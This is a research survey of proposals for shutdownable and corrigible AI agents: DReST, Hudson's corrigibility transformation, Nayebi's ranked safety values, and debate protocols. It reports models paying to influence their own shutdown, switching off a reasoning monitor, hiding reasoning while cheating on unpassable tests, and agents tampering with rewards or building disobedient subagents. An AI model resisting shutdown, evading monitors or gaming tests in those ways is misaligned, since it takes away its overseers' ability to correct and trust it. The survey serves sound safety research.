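Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a way to train such agents, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent attempts the same task many times and earns less for repeating a length it has already chosen often. On attempt i, its reward is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

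Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, n is how many earlier attempts had the same length, and k is how many lengths are available. The number of coins the agent collects is c, and m is the most it could have collected in a trajectory of that length.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent makes two attempts, collecting every available coin each time. The first attempt earns 1. The second earns 0.949 if the agent repeats the length and 1.054 if it switches. An agent that always picks the same length earns 1.949 in total, while one that picks either length with equal probability each time averages 2.001. Alternating would earn more, but the agent can't do that because it doesn't know what it chose before. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and collect as many coins as it can.

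Thornley, Roman and colleagues proposed two measures of success. For a policy π, with L as the trajectory length and C as the number of coins,

Neutrality(π) = −Σₗ P(L = l | π) · log₂ P(L = l | π)

Usefulness(π) = Σₗ P(L = l | π) · E[C | L = l, π] / Mₗ

where Mₗ is the largest average number of coins that any policy could collect in a trajectory of length l. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Choosing one of them 80% of the time scores 0.72.

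Usefulness in this sense can differ from what an owner would call useful. Suppose a short life yields at most 1 coin and a long one at most 100. An agent that chooses each life half the time and collects every available coin averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 50.5 coins. Its usefulness is 0.5 × 1/1 + 0.5 × 100/100 = 1, the maximum. An agent that always chose the long life and collected 90 coins would score only 90/100 = 0.9, despite collecting more coins on average.

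### Results in gridworlds and language models

Thornley, Roman and colleagues first tested the method on simple agents moving around small grids and found that the agents became neutral and useful. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley, extended the tests to neural-network agents and language models.

In one grid, the agent has two steps before shutdown, enough to reach a coin worth 2. Entering a certain cell delays shutdown by one step, letting the agent reach a coin worth 4 instead. A fully neutral and useful agent goes for each coin half the time. Cullen and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms and tested them on unfamiliar grids. With an ordinary reward, the agents scored 0 for neutrality under both algorithms, and 0.667 and 0.635 for usefulness. With the DReST reward, they scored 0.747 and 0.769 for neutrality, and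 0.742 for usefulness under both algorithms.

The improvement in usefulness surprised the researchers. The ordinary agents were more useful on the training grids, so the researchers suggested that choosing randomly had kept the DReST agents from fitting those grids too closely. The score measures only how well an agent does given the length it chose, so a higher score doesn't mean the DReST agents collected more coins overall.

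The language models had to choose when to shut down and how good their work would be. In one training question, an analysis could score 5 or 3 if shutdown came after 50,000 timesteps, and 9 or 7 if it came after 100,000. DReST rewarded the models for choosing at random between the 5 and the 9. After training, four models scored between 0.648 and 0.880 for neutrality on new kinds of task, compared with at most 0.058 for their ordinarily trained counterparts. All four scored at least 0.99 for usefulness.

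Another test measured whether the models would accept lower scores to influence when shutdown happened. In one question, a legal summary would score 3 if shutdown came early and 9 if it came late, and the chance of a late shutdown was 35%. The model could spend time raising that chance to 75%, but the summary would then score only 1 or 7. This would raise the average score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would decline because the summary would be worse whenever shutdown came.

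*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, as revised in October 2026, gives the share of answers in which the models paid. The last two columns come from a version in which paying brought a smaller gain in the average score:

| Model | Ordinary training | DReST | Ordinary training, small gain | DReST, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
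| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

DReST lowered the share in every case. Two of the models fell below 50% on the small-gain test, which suggests that DReST did more than add noise, since noise would have moved the results towards 50%. The models still made sensible choices on most control questions. For example, they paid in only 3% to 8% of answers when doing so would have also lowered the average score.

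The remaining rates are still far from the zero that neutrality requires. The result for gpt-oss-20b fits the theory especially badly. Its neutrality score of 0.880 is close to the 0.90 that a fair coin would average on this test, which took only eight answers per question, yet it paid to influence shutdown three-quarters of the time. Thornley thought no competent agent would choose at random in one case and pay to influence the outcome in another. The result is a local counterexample to the expectation that models trained to choose lengths at random will also refuse to pay. It doesn't refute the proof, which assumes that they refuse, and Thornley could reply that more capable models will be more consistent.

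In another control question, the models could influence shutdown in a way that improved their work at one or both trajectory lengths and harmed it at neither. The DReST models chose to do so 95% to 100% of the time. Cullen and colleagues counted this as sensible behaviour, and neutrality requires it. But the same choice leads an agent to dismantle the robotic arm.

The October revision also corrected an earlier result. The previous version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported that DReST cut the average probability of influencing shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in another. The researchers later found that the order of the options had partly caused these reductions. In the published example, declining to influence shutdown was option (a), so a model that had come to favour the first option would have looked neutral. They switched to larger models, randomised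 the order and let the models reason before answering. DReST still reduced the probability, but by a much smaller proportion.

### Does the theorem leave out the request?

Thorstad accepts Thornley's mathematics but doubts that it shows how hard shutdown would be when it mattered most. He describes a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but once told to drop it, he would rather drop it. Thornley's theorem describes an agent's preferences leaving aside whether anyone has asked it to shut down.

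Thorstad argues that a shutdown request changes the agent's beliefs. Suppose that the agent values continuing to run at 10 if no catastrophe results and at −1,000 if one does, and that it estimates the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%. Continuing is then worth about 9, and shutting down is worth 0. If an urgent request raises the estimate to 5%, continuing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, and the agent prefers to shut down. The theorem implies that it will then try to get its shutdown button pressed. Thorstad doesn't count this as a failure, since an agent about to cause a catastrophe should encourage its own shutdown.

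A request can also change what an agent's actions mean. An agent that cares about human preferences may not generally mind tampering with its shutdown button, but it will mind after somebody has told it to stop. This violates the assumption that the agent doesn't care about tampering in itself.

Thornley had already argued that trainers couldn't rely on an aversion to tampering. Thorstad responds that trainers would need to train that specific aversion only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. He considers failing to do everything people want a much smaller fault, and gives the example of his dog, which sometimes disobeys him but would never eat him.

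They disagree about how badly training might go wrong. A shutdown request is evidence that people expect a bad outcome, but it changes the agent's choice only if the agent also considers that outcome bad. The paperclip maximiser would learn that people were alarmed and still have no reason to stop. Carey's faulty robot ignored shutdown orders for the same reason. Thorstad challenges only the inference from the theorem to the conclusion that dangerous agents will be hard to shut down, not the theorem itself.

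### What does neutrality cost?

Thorstad's objection to the remedy is global, because it challenges the claim that neutral agents are useful. He compares them to a person who reasons that they shouldn't pay tax because they would be better off with the money whether or not they go to jail. This person ignores that paying makes jail less likely, just as a neutral agent ignores that its actions can give it more time to work.

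Thorstad says that extending the grid can make the loss arbitrarily large. This is true of the number of coins lost, but with two lengths a fully neutral and useful agent still averages at least half of what the best agent would collect. That share can be much lower with more lengths. If nine lengths yield 1 coin each and the tenth yields 100, an agent that picks evenly among them averages only 10.9 coins.

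Thornley had answered a similar charge before Thorstad made it. In an example from the philosopher James Joyce, a shady character asks for $10 to protect a parked car. Whether the owner returns to a smashed or intact windscreen, they would rather not have paid, but they should still pay because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley says the reasoning against paying fails because the owner prefers paying and having an intact windscreen to keeping the money and having a smashed one. A POST agent has no corresponding preference for a longer trajectory, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

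That reply defends the agent's consistency, but its owner may still want the 100 coins. Thornley argues separately that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense, and many tasks don't depend on the agent extending its own running time. Cullen and colleagues concede that the expected number of coins would fit the ordinary meaning of usefulness better than their own measure does. An agent that did well by that standard would always choose the longer life in their example grid, which POST forbids. They plan to test ordinary usefulness in later work.

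The formal measure of usefulness resembles monster-barring, since an agent can miss half the available coins and still count as fully useful. But the researchers openly distinguished this measure from ordinary usefulness and wrote their technical terms in capitals to mark the difference.

### Money pumps, subagents and planning for survival

An older objection to incomplete preferences is that others could exploit an agent that has them. Suppose an agent prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either one. It may swap mint with chocolate chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something it likes less than what it started with. Critics worry that a capable agent would notice this danger and complete its preferences to avoid it. Thornley's theorems would then apply to it, so the objection is global if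 it succeeds.

Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, such as never accepting plain mint after giving up mint with chips. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past choices affect present ones like this. Thornley answers that designers need only an agent that can behave this way, whether or not philosophers would call it rational.

Subagents are a problem for this proposal, as they were for utility indifference. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, which grew out of a discussion of Petersen's work, says that the goal after a button press should presumably include shutting down the AI's tools and "children". When a reader of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* raised the issue, a defender conceded that POST alone guarantees nothing about subagents. A POST agent would create them if doing so helped enough at every trajectory length.

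The defender offered two reasons for hope. The easiest way for an agent to make a subagent is to copy itself, and the copy would be neutral too. A neutral agent also wouldn't give up anything to delay shutdown by hiding what it was doing, so people would probably notice. These reasons make the failure less likely but don't rule it out. The case is a global counterexample if the proposal has to meet the 2015 desideratum about subagents, but Thornley's claim was narrower and concerned whether the agent itself resists shutdown.

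Thornley uses a stronger form of neutrality to argue that his POST agents would be useful. An agent with this neutrality maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each trajectory length is. Rubi Hudson, who has proposed a different way to make agents accept shutdown, objects that such an agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown order as if it were certain.

Suppose a shutdown order has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The agent can tidy up its work, which is worth 1 if it shuts down now, or stockpile materials, which is worth 100 if it survives. An ordinary maximiser would tidy up, because stockpiling is worth only 0.0001 on average. But if the agent gives equal weight to shutting down now and surviving, regardless of their probabilities, tidying up is worth 0.5 and stockpiling is worth 50. The agent won't give up anything to make the shutdown fail, but it will stockpile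 materials that it will almost certainly never use.

Thornley compares his agents to people who are certain that they can't affect their chance of dying at each moment. Such people could still plan around when they were likely to die, which suggests a possible answer. An agent would tidy up if it weighted each length by a realistic estimate of its probability and updated that estimate when the shutdown order arrived. But designers would have to let the order change the weights without letting the agent's own attempts to resist change them. If the order doesn't change the weights, Hudson's case is a global counterexample to the claim that the agent is otherwise competent, although the proof that it won't give anything up to resist shutdown still holds.

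## Transformed goals and ranked safety values, 2025–2026

Two recent proposals aim to satisfy all five of the 2015 desiderata for the shutdown problem. Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto starts with any goal and changes the reward so that the agent accepts correction. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University adds four safety values to the agent's task and gives each more weight than the task.

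### A refusal that costs nothing

An agent that can't refuse a shutdown order has a reason to stop the order from arriving. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) lets the agent refuse but removes its reason to do so. The method covers only updates, including shutdown orders, sent through channels the developers have designated, so the agent may still resist other interference.

Suppose a robot in a small grid world is heading for a goal worth 10. The direct route crosses a tile that sends a shutdown order half the time. The robot can first make a detour, at a cost of 1, to a button that disables the tile. With each move, it also decides whether to accept or refuse any order that arrives. With a bonus of 1 for accepting, its options are worth:

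| Option | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept | 5 | 11 |
| Detour, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept | 9 | 10 |

Under the original goal, a robot that couldn't refuse would take the detour, because 9 is more than 5. If it can refuse for free, it takes the direct route and ignores the order. The transformed goal values each route as though the robot had refused, then adds the bonus if it actually accepts:

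R(a, accept) = Q(a, refuse) + δ

R(a, refuse) = Q(a, refuse)

Here Q is the total reward the agent expects under its original goal, and δ is the bonus. Any positive bonus works, because it raises the value of both routes equally and so doesn't affect which one the robot takes. The robot earns the bonus for being willing to accept an order, whether or not one arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking a shutdown. The chess robot did have an incentive to provoke one, because it earned 120 points for shutting down.

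Hudson's training algorithm uses a network with two outputs: a policy that chooses actions and a critic that predicts their value.

1. The agent chooses an action and decides whether to accept updates.
2. The critic estimates what the action would earn under the original goal if the agent refused.
3. The algorithm uses this estimate as the reward and adds δ if the agent chose to accept.
4. It makes actions with above-average rewards more likely, and corrects the critic using the results the agent actually obtained. It does this only after the agent has chosen to accept updates.

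A mistake by the critic can't make refusing look better than accepting, because the same estimate applies to both. But the critic has to learn what happens after a refusal. In *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, a forum post about the work, Hudson says the agent must therefore sometimes actually refuse, but conjectures that these refusals could become vanishingly rare.

### What the theorem guarantees

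Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if designated updates had no effect. The theorem states that the transformed goal is corrigible, and that until the first order arrives, the agent does as well by its original goal as it would have done without the change. It rests on several conditions:

- The agent must be short-sighted, caring only about its immediate reward. It can still act with the future in mind, because the critic's estimate covers later results.
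- The original goal must not value its own survival. Wanting many paperclips is acceptable, but wanting to remain an agent that makes paperclips isn't.
- The world must respond in the same way to an agent with either goal. The claim about performance needs this condition.
- Blocking an order must always cost something. If it is free, the transformed goal doesn't discourage it.

The transformation removes the coin counterexample to the 2015 formula, in which the agent gained by building an arm to press the button if the coin landed tails. Hudson's agent considers what would happen if it refused the order, and it would learn nothing about the coin by refusing, so it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 with or without the arm. Hudson also proposes giving the reward after the agent chooses an action but before it carries the action out, so that it can't gain by tampering with its own beliefs or goal.

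An agent that wants metal will still dismantle the robotic arm that presses the shutdown button, because the metal is useful even to an agent that can refuse every order. Under Hudson's definition this agent is corrigible, since it isn't dismantling the arm to avoid shutdown. The proposal therefore requires developers to make sure that an agent loses something by disrupting a designated channel. Turning the counterexample into a condition is lemma incorporation, as with Thornley's condition on resisting shutdown.

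Under the basic transformation, the agent also prefers careless construction software, worth 10.01, to careful software, worth 10. Hudson's extension lets an agent refuse updates on behalf of every agent it creates, so it loses nothing by making them obedient. A penalty then outweighs any gain from making them disobedient. The penalty requires a list of the actions that create disobedient agents, and Hudson warns that an agent may sacrifice some value to take actions that technically fall outside it. Soares and colleagues had objected to penalties for deception on the same grounds.

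Hudson has also argued that developers could treat subagents separately, as part of the problem of avoiding irreversible harm. *Simplifying corrigibility*, a LessWrong discussion, treats manipulation similarly. When a commenter asked whether corrigibility included not manipulating programmers, a respondent classed it under safe exploration. This resembles monster-barring because it narrows the meaning of corrigibility without preventing manipulation.

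Armstrong's blackmail case still works against the transformed agent. Suppose a shutdown order is coming, and somebody offers to take 1 unit now and return 2 if the agent refuses the order. The agent values the deal as though it will refuse, so it expects to gain 1 and agrees. It then accepts the order and loses 1. The theorem still holds because it compares performance only up to the first shutdown order.

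The stockpiling case that Hudson raised against Thornley's agents has a counterpart here. An agent that expects a shutdown order tonight will stockpile materials for tomorrow when it should be tidying up, because it plans as though it will refuse the order.

### Results in gridworlds and language models

Hudson's first experiment used two shutdown tiles, only one of which was a designated channel. Each tile shut the agent down 90% of the time unless the agent had disabled it. The agent should therefore disable only the other tile. Hudson trained five versions of the agent 64 times each. With both tiles active at the start, the results were:

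| Version | Accepted shutdown | Disabled the designated tile |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed goal | 89.1% | 3.1% |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9.4% | 10.9% |
| Small reward for shutting down | 6.3% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary training | 6.3% | 10.9% |
| Unable to refuse | 0.0% | 62.5% |

The transformed agents accepted nearly every order they received. When the designated tile was already off, they reached their destination every time. The agents that couldn't refuse often took the detour, as expected from the arithmetic.

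The result for the large reward is less informative. An agent that earns 128 for shutting down and 32 for reaching its destination should step on the tile repeatedly until an order arrives, but these agents didn't learn to do so. All the agents began with 512 practice episodes in which they refused shutdown, and had only 1,024 more to learn a different behavior.

In the second experiment, agents collected fruit. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that made the agent pick only ripe fruit. The transformed agents accepted the update in 95% to 98% of trials, depending on how much fruit there was, compared with about 5% after ordinary training. A large reward for accepting worked almost as well when fruit was plentiful, but acceptance fell from 96% to 74% when fruit was scarce. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit.

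Hudson also tried the idea on language models, using 64 coding problems whose tests no honest solution could pass. The prompt told the models to cheat without getting caught by a monitor that read their reasoning. In one version the models could switch the monitor off, and in another the prompt told them to act as though they would switch it off without actually doing it.

| Model | Switched off the monitor | Switched it off with the transformed goal | Hid their reasoning when they had no switch | Hid it with the transformed goal |
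|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.8% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 100.0% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 0.0% |

The fall in the first pair of columns is weak evidence for the method, since the prompt had told the models not to switch the monitor off. Kimi-K2.5's result for hidden reasoning is more interesting, because the prompt didn't forbid hiding. It suggests that a model planning as though nobody will be watching has less reason to conceal its plans. But Hudson changed only the prompt and didn't train these models on a transformed reward. *Corrigibility Transformation*, as presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes the language-model result as applying at the prompt level.

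### Objections to the transformation

A commenter on Hudson's forum post objected that most current reinforcement learning adjusts a policy directly and doesn't estimate the value of each action. Hudson replied that a critic could score a sample of possible actions and training could then favour the best ones. The commenter added that the critic must learn from many steps in a setting where the agent isn't yet corrigible, which seemed feasible only in simulation. Hudson suggested starting from a model that already understood the world, and said that training any advanced agent carried the same danger.

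Their other disagreement was about causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes. Hudson assumed that the agent reasons this way. The commenter said that language models could follow other theories, and that training shapes a policy as a whole, not isolated choices. An agent that treated its choice as settling what its later selves would do might give up the bonus at each step so that they all kept the original goal. Hudson conceded that nobody had a robust way to train agents to use causal decision theory, but thought it was the likely default.

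Hudson was highly confident of the results within the model but only moderately confident that the model captured what mattered. The construction was so simple that Hudson worried "it can't be that easy". Hudson also noted that a corrigible agent may do permanent damage before anyone corrects it, and that developers still need to know what correction to make.

### Nayebi's impossibility result

Nayebi (2025) begins *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* by arguing that a single reward can't meet all five desiderata in every environment with certain features. In these environments, the agent can switch itself off, after which it earns nothing. It can also tamper with its reward, fixing it at more than twice the highest genuine reward. Some catastrophes earn a positive reward because the designers measured the wrong thing.

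Suppose an agent earns at most 1 per step by working honestly and 3 per step by tampering with its reward, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Honest work is worth at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, tampering is worth 30, and switching off is worth 0. The agent tampers, and it avoids switching off whenever it expects to earn anything by continuing. If it can get a valuable resource only by causing a catastrophe, it causes the catastrophe.

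Nayebi's remedy is to score five values separately and add them up with unequal weights. These weights satisfy the conditions in the proof:

| Value | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off | 10 |
| Switch access | 0, or as low as −1 for changing whether the off switch works | 8 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
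| Low impact | 0, or as low as −1 for changing which other goals remain achievable | 5 |
| Task | Between −1 and +1 | 1 |

Even if waiting goes as badly as possible on the other values, the agent scores 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2. Acting alone scores at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3, so the agent waits. The smallest penalty for impact must also outweigh any possible gain from the task. If that penalty is 0.5, it lowers the score by 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, while the task can raise it by at most 2.

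The weighted total is also a single number, but Nayebi explains in the 2026 workshop version that the impossibility result doesn't apply to it because the safety values always outweigh the task. The result therefore doesn't rule out every single-number goal. Like Thornley's theorems, it identifies features that a safe design has to avoid.

### What the ranking proves

Nayebi's first theorem covers a single round of the off-switch game and states that the best policy always waits for approval, tells the truth and minimises its impact. This removes several earlier counterexamples:

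- Carey's faulty robot calculated a harmful action as worth +54. A cap on the task score stops such an error from outweighing deference.
- Neth's assistant stopped asking because the answer might mislead it. Nayebi's agent asks regardless of how reliable the user is.
- In the file-deletion example, Garber and colleagues found that the best plan sometimes bypassed the user. Nayebi's agent never does so. This costs the user 0.75 on average if the assistant can't say which code it has, and nothing if it can.

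Deference alone doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Nayebi describes a case in which the action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1 and the overseer approves everything. A perfectly corrigible agent then takes the action and produces −2. To prove that people benefit, Nayebi adds Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution. This case violates both. Carey and Everitt had wanted the agent to help keep its overseer vigilant, whereas Nayebi assumes the overseer is vigilant.

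The second theorem allows for errors in the agent's planning and in its learned scores. With the example weights, the chance of breaking a safety rule is at most 3.2 times the sum of the planning error and four times the score error. If the planning error is 0.01 and the score error is 0.005, that chance is at most 3.2 × (0.01 + 4 × 0.005) = 9.6%.

The third theorem extends this to many rounds and lets the agent create other agents. It deals with the careless-software counterexample by requiring every new agent to inherit the same five values, a condition that designers have to enforce.

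The guarantee over many rounds applies only to quite short-sighted agents. The agent might break a rule now to gain in later rounds. If M is the largest possible score in one round and each round counts γ times as much as the one before, the proof requires the present loss to exceed

2M × γ/(1 − γ)

The loss from a single round can't exceed 2M, so the condition fails whenever γ is 1/2 or more. When γ is 1/2, a reward ten rounds away counts for only 1/1,024 of its value. At 0.95, the value used in Hudson's gridworlds, the loss would have to exceed 38M. For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards, but an equal cap on every round lowers both the largest possible loss and the amount the loss must exceed.

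The claim that people benefit over many rounds is even weaker, because it requires the worst safe round to be worth at least as much as the best possible one.

### What nobody can check

Nayebi also considers an agent whose values an attacker has overwritten. No program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. An agent could run some other program and misbehave only if that program finishes. A checker that worked for every agent could therefore tell whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Nayebi extends the result to debate and amplification. People can still prove that particular agents are safe.

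Nayebi argues that a checker can test an agent over a limited number of steps by running it repeatedly. The proof in the July 2025 version has a gap because it defines a safe agent as one with no chance of breaking the rules, but the test passes any agent whose estimated chance is below 1/4. An agent that breaks the rules in one run out of ten would usually pass. This local counterexample does not affect the theorems about the five values.

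Nayebi narrowed the main claim after the first version. In July 2025, Nayebi called the proposal the "first implementable framework" for corrigibility and suggested ways to measure each value in language models. By November, Nayebi claimed a complete formal solution "in the off-switch game". The workshop version adds that this isn't a ready-made solution for current language models.

In that version, Nayebi also answers some possible objections. One is that an agent could mislead people with true statements. Nayebi says the low-impact value would block this if it led to irreversible results, but that depends on choosing measures of impact that would register the harm. Another is that an agent might hoard ways of reaching its off switch. Nayebi replies that the switch-access value rewards leaving access unchanged, not increasing it.

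### Do the papers agree about earlier failures?

Hudson and Nayebi describe their predecessors' faults as follows:

| Earlier proposal | Hudson | Nayebi |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Agents manipulate their own beliefs and may create incorrigible agents | Doesn't ensure honesty or obedient subagents |
| Off-switch game | The agent must already want what the human wants | Giving the human more information can make the agent defer less |
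| Safe interruptibility | The agent's model must leave out the agent and its shutdown signals | Doesn't ensure honesty or obedient subagents |
| Carey and Everitt's conditions | Two of the three depend on the goal that developers choose | Someone must specify what the human values |
| Same-length preferences | Very unlikely events can dominate decisions | Not discussed |

They agree that utility indifference fails to control subagents, as Soares and colleagues had proved. Most of their other criticisms are compatible but concern different requirements. For example, Nayebi counts honesty as part of corrigibility, but Hudson does not. Holtman has similarly said that whether corrigibility is solved depends on which kind of corrigibility people mean and what they count as a solution.

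Hudson and Nayebi also haven't tested their proposals against each other's in print. Hudson's October 2025 paper doesn't cite Nayebi. Nayebi thanks Hudson for feedback in the workshop paper but doesn't cite the transformation.

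## Repairing debate, 2023–2026

Barnes and Christiano had thought debate might still work for an argument short enough to write out in full, or for one so robust that only many errors could overturn it. Theorists later designed a protocol for each kind of argument.

### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) considered an AI that drafts contracts, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. Experts can't read every draft closely enough to train the AI. In the simplest version of their protocol, one debater writes out every step of the case for its answer. The other, which may have to read all the steps, names one it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that one, even if the case has 10,000 steps.

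An obfuscated argument depends on unwritten steps. If every step is written out and small enough for a person to judge, an opponent that can predict people's judgments can check the steps in order until it finds the flawed one. This takes little more computing power than solving the problem, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

People don't always agree, so another version treats human judgment as probabilistic. Suppose the debaters are reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One leaves out a study and predicts that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If the other objects, human raters vote, and the first debater wins when the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

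Small errors in such predictions can add up. If each of 10,000 judgments is off by a hundredth of a percentage point, the final probability could be off by as much as 100 points. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore assumed that the final probability moves by at most K times the largest shift in any one judgment. The number of votes needed then grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. But with the constants in the published protocol, settling one dispute would take tens of millions of votes even if K were 1.

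This repair requires somebody to write everything down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later gave the example of a programmer who must explain in advance why every piece of the code works, so that the documentation already contains an answer to any objection a reviewer might raise. Recursive debate would have let the reviewer go straight to one suspicious function. In Lakatos's terms, the repair is close to exception-barring. Like Beta's restriction of the theorem to convex polyhedra, it limits the claim to a domain where the counterexample can't occur and gives up many cases that a better theorem might cover.

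### A round of prover-estimator debate

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, described a protocol that keeps the recursion but changes the opponent's job. They call the two AI systems Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator:

1. Alice answers a question, and Bob estimates the probability that her claim is true.
2. Alice says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
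3. Bob estimates the probability of each subclaim.
4. If the new estimates are inconsistent with the old one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains. If they are inconsistent in the other direction, she loses.
5. Alice picks a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged, and they repeat the process. In the last round, a person judges the remaining subclaim directly.

Alice and Bob play a zero-sum game. Alice now has to find the error in Bob's estimates, instead of Bob having to find the error in her argument.

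Suppose Alice claims that a program calculates taxes correctly and offers four test results as subclaims. Everyone agrees that the claim stands if at least three of the results are right, and in fact all four are. The stakes are 1/4 for the initial estimate, 1/2 for the consistency check and 1 for the final judgment. Alice first earns 1/4 times the probability that Bob gave her answer. After that, she earns the stake times the size of his error, if she has predicted its direction. Using the scoring in the corrected paper, her average earnings are:

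| Bob's strategy | Initial estimate | Consistency check | Final judgment | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 20%, then tells the truth about the tests | 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Says 20% and keeps up the lie | 0.05 | 0 | 1 × 0.4 = 0.40 | 0.45 |

To keep up the lie, Bob must give an 80% chance that at least two tests are wrong. This requires him to give at least one test a 40% chance of being wrong, and Alice sends that test to the judge. Either way, he loses 0.2 by lying.

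The stakes double each round in this example. Brown-Cohen and Irving call the growth factor the reward ratio. It has to be large enough that Bob loses more when the lie is exposed than he gained in total by telling it.

### Why a liar gains nothing on average

Now suppose the program is faulty, and Alice defends it with ten subclaims that must all be true. One is false, but neither debater knows which. Under the old rules, Bob would have had to find the false one. Here he gives her main claim a probability of 0% and each subclaim 90%, adding that exactly one of them is false. These estimates are consistent, so Alice earns nothing from the check.

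If she picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Saying that it is too high also averages 0. She would have earned 0.25 by telling the truth about a sound program.

In general, Bob's estimates can be wrong as long as Alice can't predict how. The proof that such a Bob exists starts with uninformed guesses and corrects them whenever Alice could exploit a pattern in his errors. The number of corrections needed is limited, so Bob doesn't have to be much more complex than Alice. But nobody can carry out the procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. Developers have to hope that training finds a similar Bob. The bound on his complexity also contains the factor 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a million.

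A commenter on the announcement asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the example, she would choose the false subclaim, say that 90% was too high, and earn 0.9. Irving replied that the protocol assumes the two have the same knowledge, as they might if they were copies of one model and Bob could see Alice's reasoning or context. If Alice were a stronger or very different model, she could make arguments that Bob couldn't answer. The commenter hadn't seen this assumption, which Lakatos would have called a hidden lemma, stated anywhere. Irving suggested that he and his colleagues had taken it for granted for so long that they forgot to mention it.

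### Why the honest prover needs stability

Theorists want such a protocol to be complete, meaning that it accepts a true claim when it is argued honestly, and sound, meaning that it does not accept a false claim. The liar's ten-part argument illustrated soundness. Completeness is harder to achieve when an honest Alice needs ten subclaims.

Suppose all ten subclaims are true, and Bob says that Alice's main claim has a 20% chance of being true. He can support this by saying there is an 80% chance that exactly one subclaim is false, which gives each subclaim a 92% chance of being true. With the same stakes as before, Alice earns 0.05 at the start, nothing from the consistency check and 0.08 from the judge. Her total of 0.13 is less than the 0.25 that Bob would have paid her for telling the truth, so Bob profits by casting a little doubt on each subclaim.

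The protocol therefore needs stability, the condition that small errors in the estimated probability of subclaims do not change the verdict on the main claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure it with a number, ρ:

error in the main claim ≤ ρ × largest error in any subclaim

For the four tests, ρ is 2, because overturning the claim requires at least two of them to fail. For the ten subclaims, it is 10. If designers made the stakes grow tenfold each round instead of doubling, Bob would lose by lying. But the initial stake would shrink to 1/100, so Alice would earn only 0.01 more for honesty than for an obfuscated lie. Training would need many more debates to detect such a small difference.

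Soundness doesn't depend on stability, since the liar's argument was just as fragile and still earned her no reward. The protocol can't distinguish a sound but fragile argument from an obfuscated one, so it rewards neither.

### Barnes's reply

In the comments, Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. She called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, "a bit misleading" and believed it was going to change, but the corrected version of July 2026 still has the same title.

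She objected that the protocol doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano had started from. Jacob Pfau, who had worked with Irving on the case for debate's safety, asked whether she had already known that obfuscation need only threaten completeness, not soundness. She said she had always thought of it that way. Anyone could get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was accepting honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, such as the long proof that a primality test works. If every step of a proof is necessary, a small doubt about each can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion, so the proof isn't stable.

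One reason Barnes saw for hope was that the problem might be rare in practice. Liars might find obfuscated arguments hard to construct, or honest debaters might usually have a short, stable argument. She suspected that the honest side in her own experiments could have used more independent lines of evidence. But she also thought exceptions were easy to find, such as translating a language that no supervisor knows.

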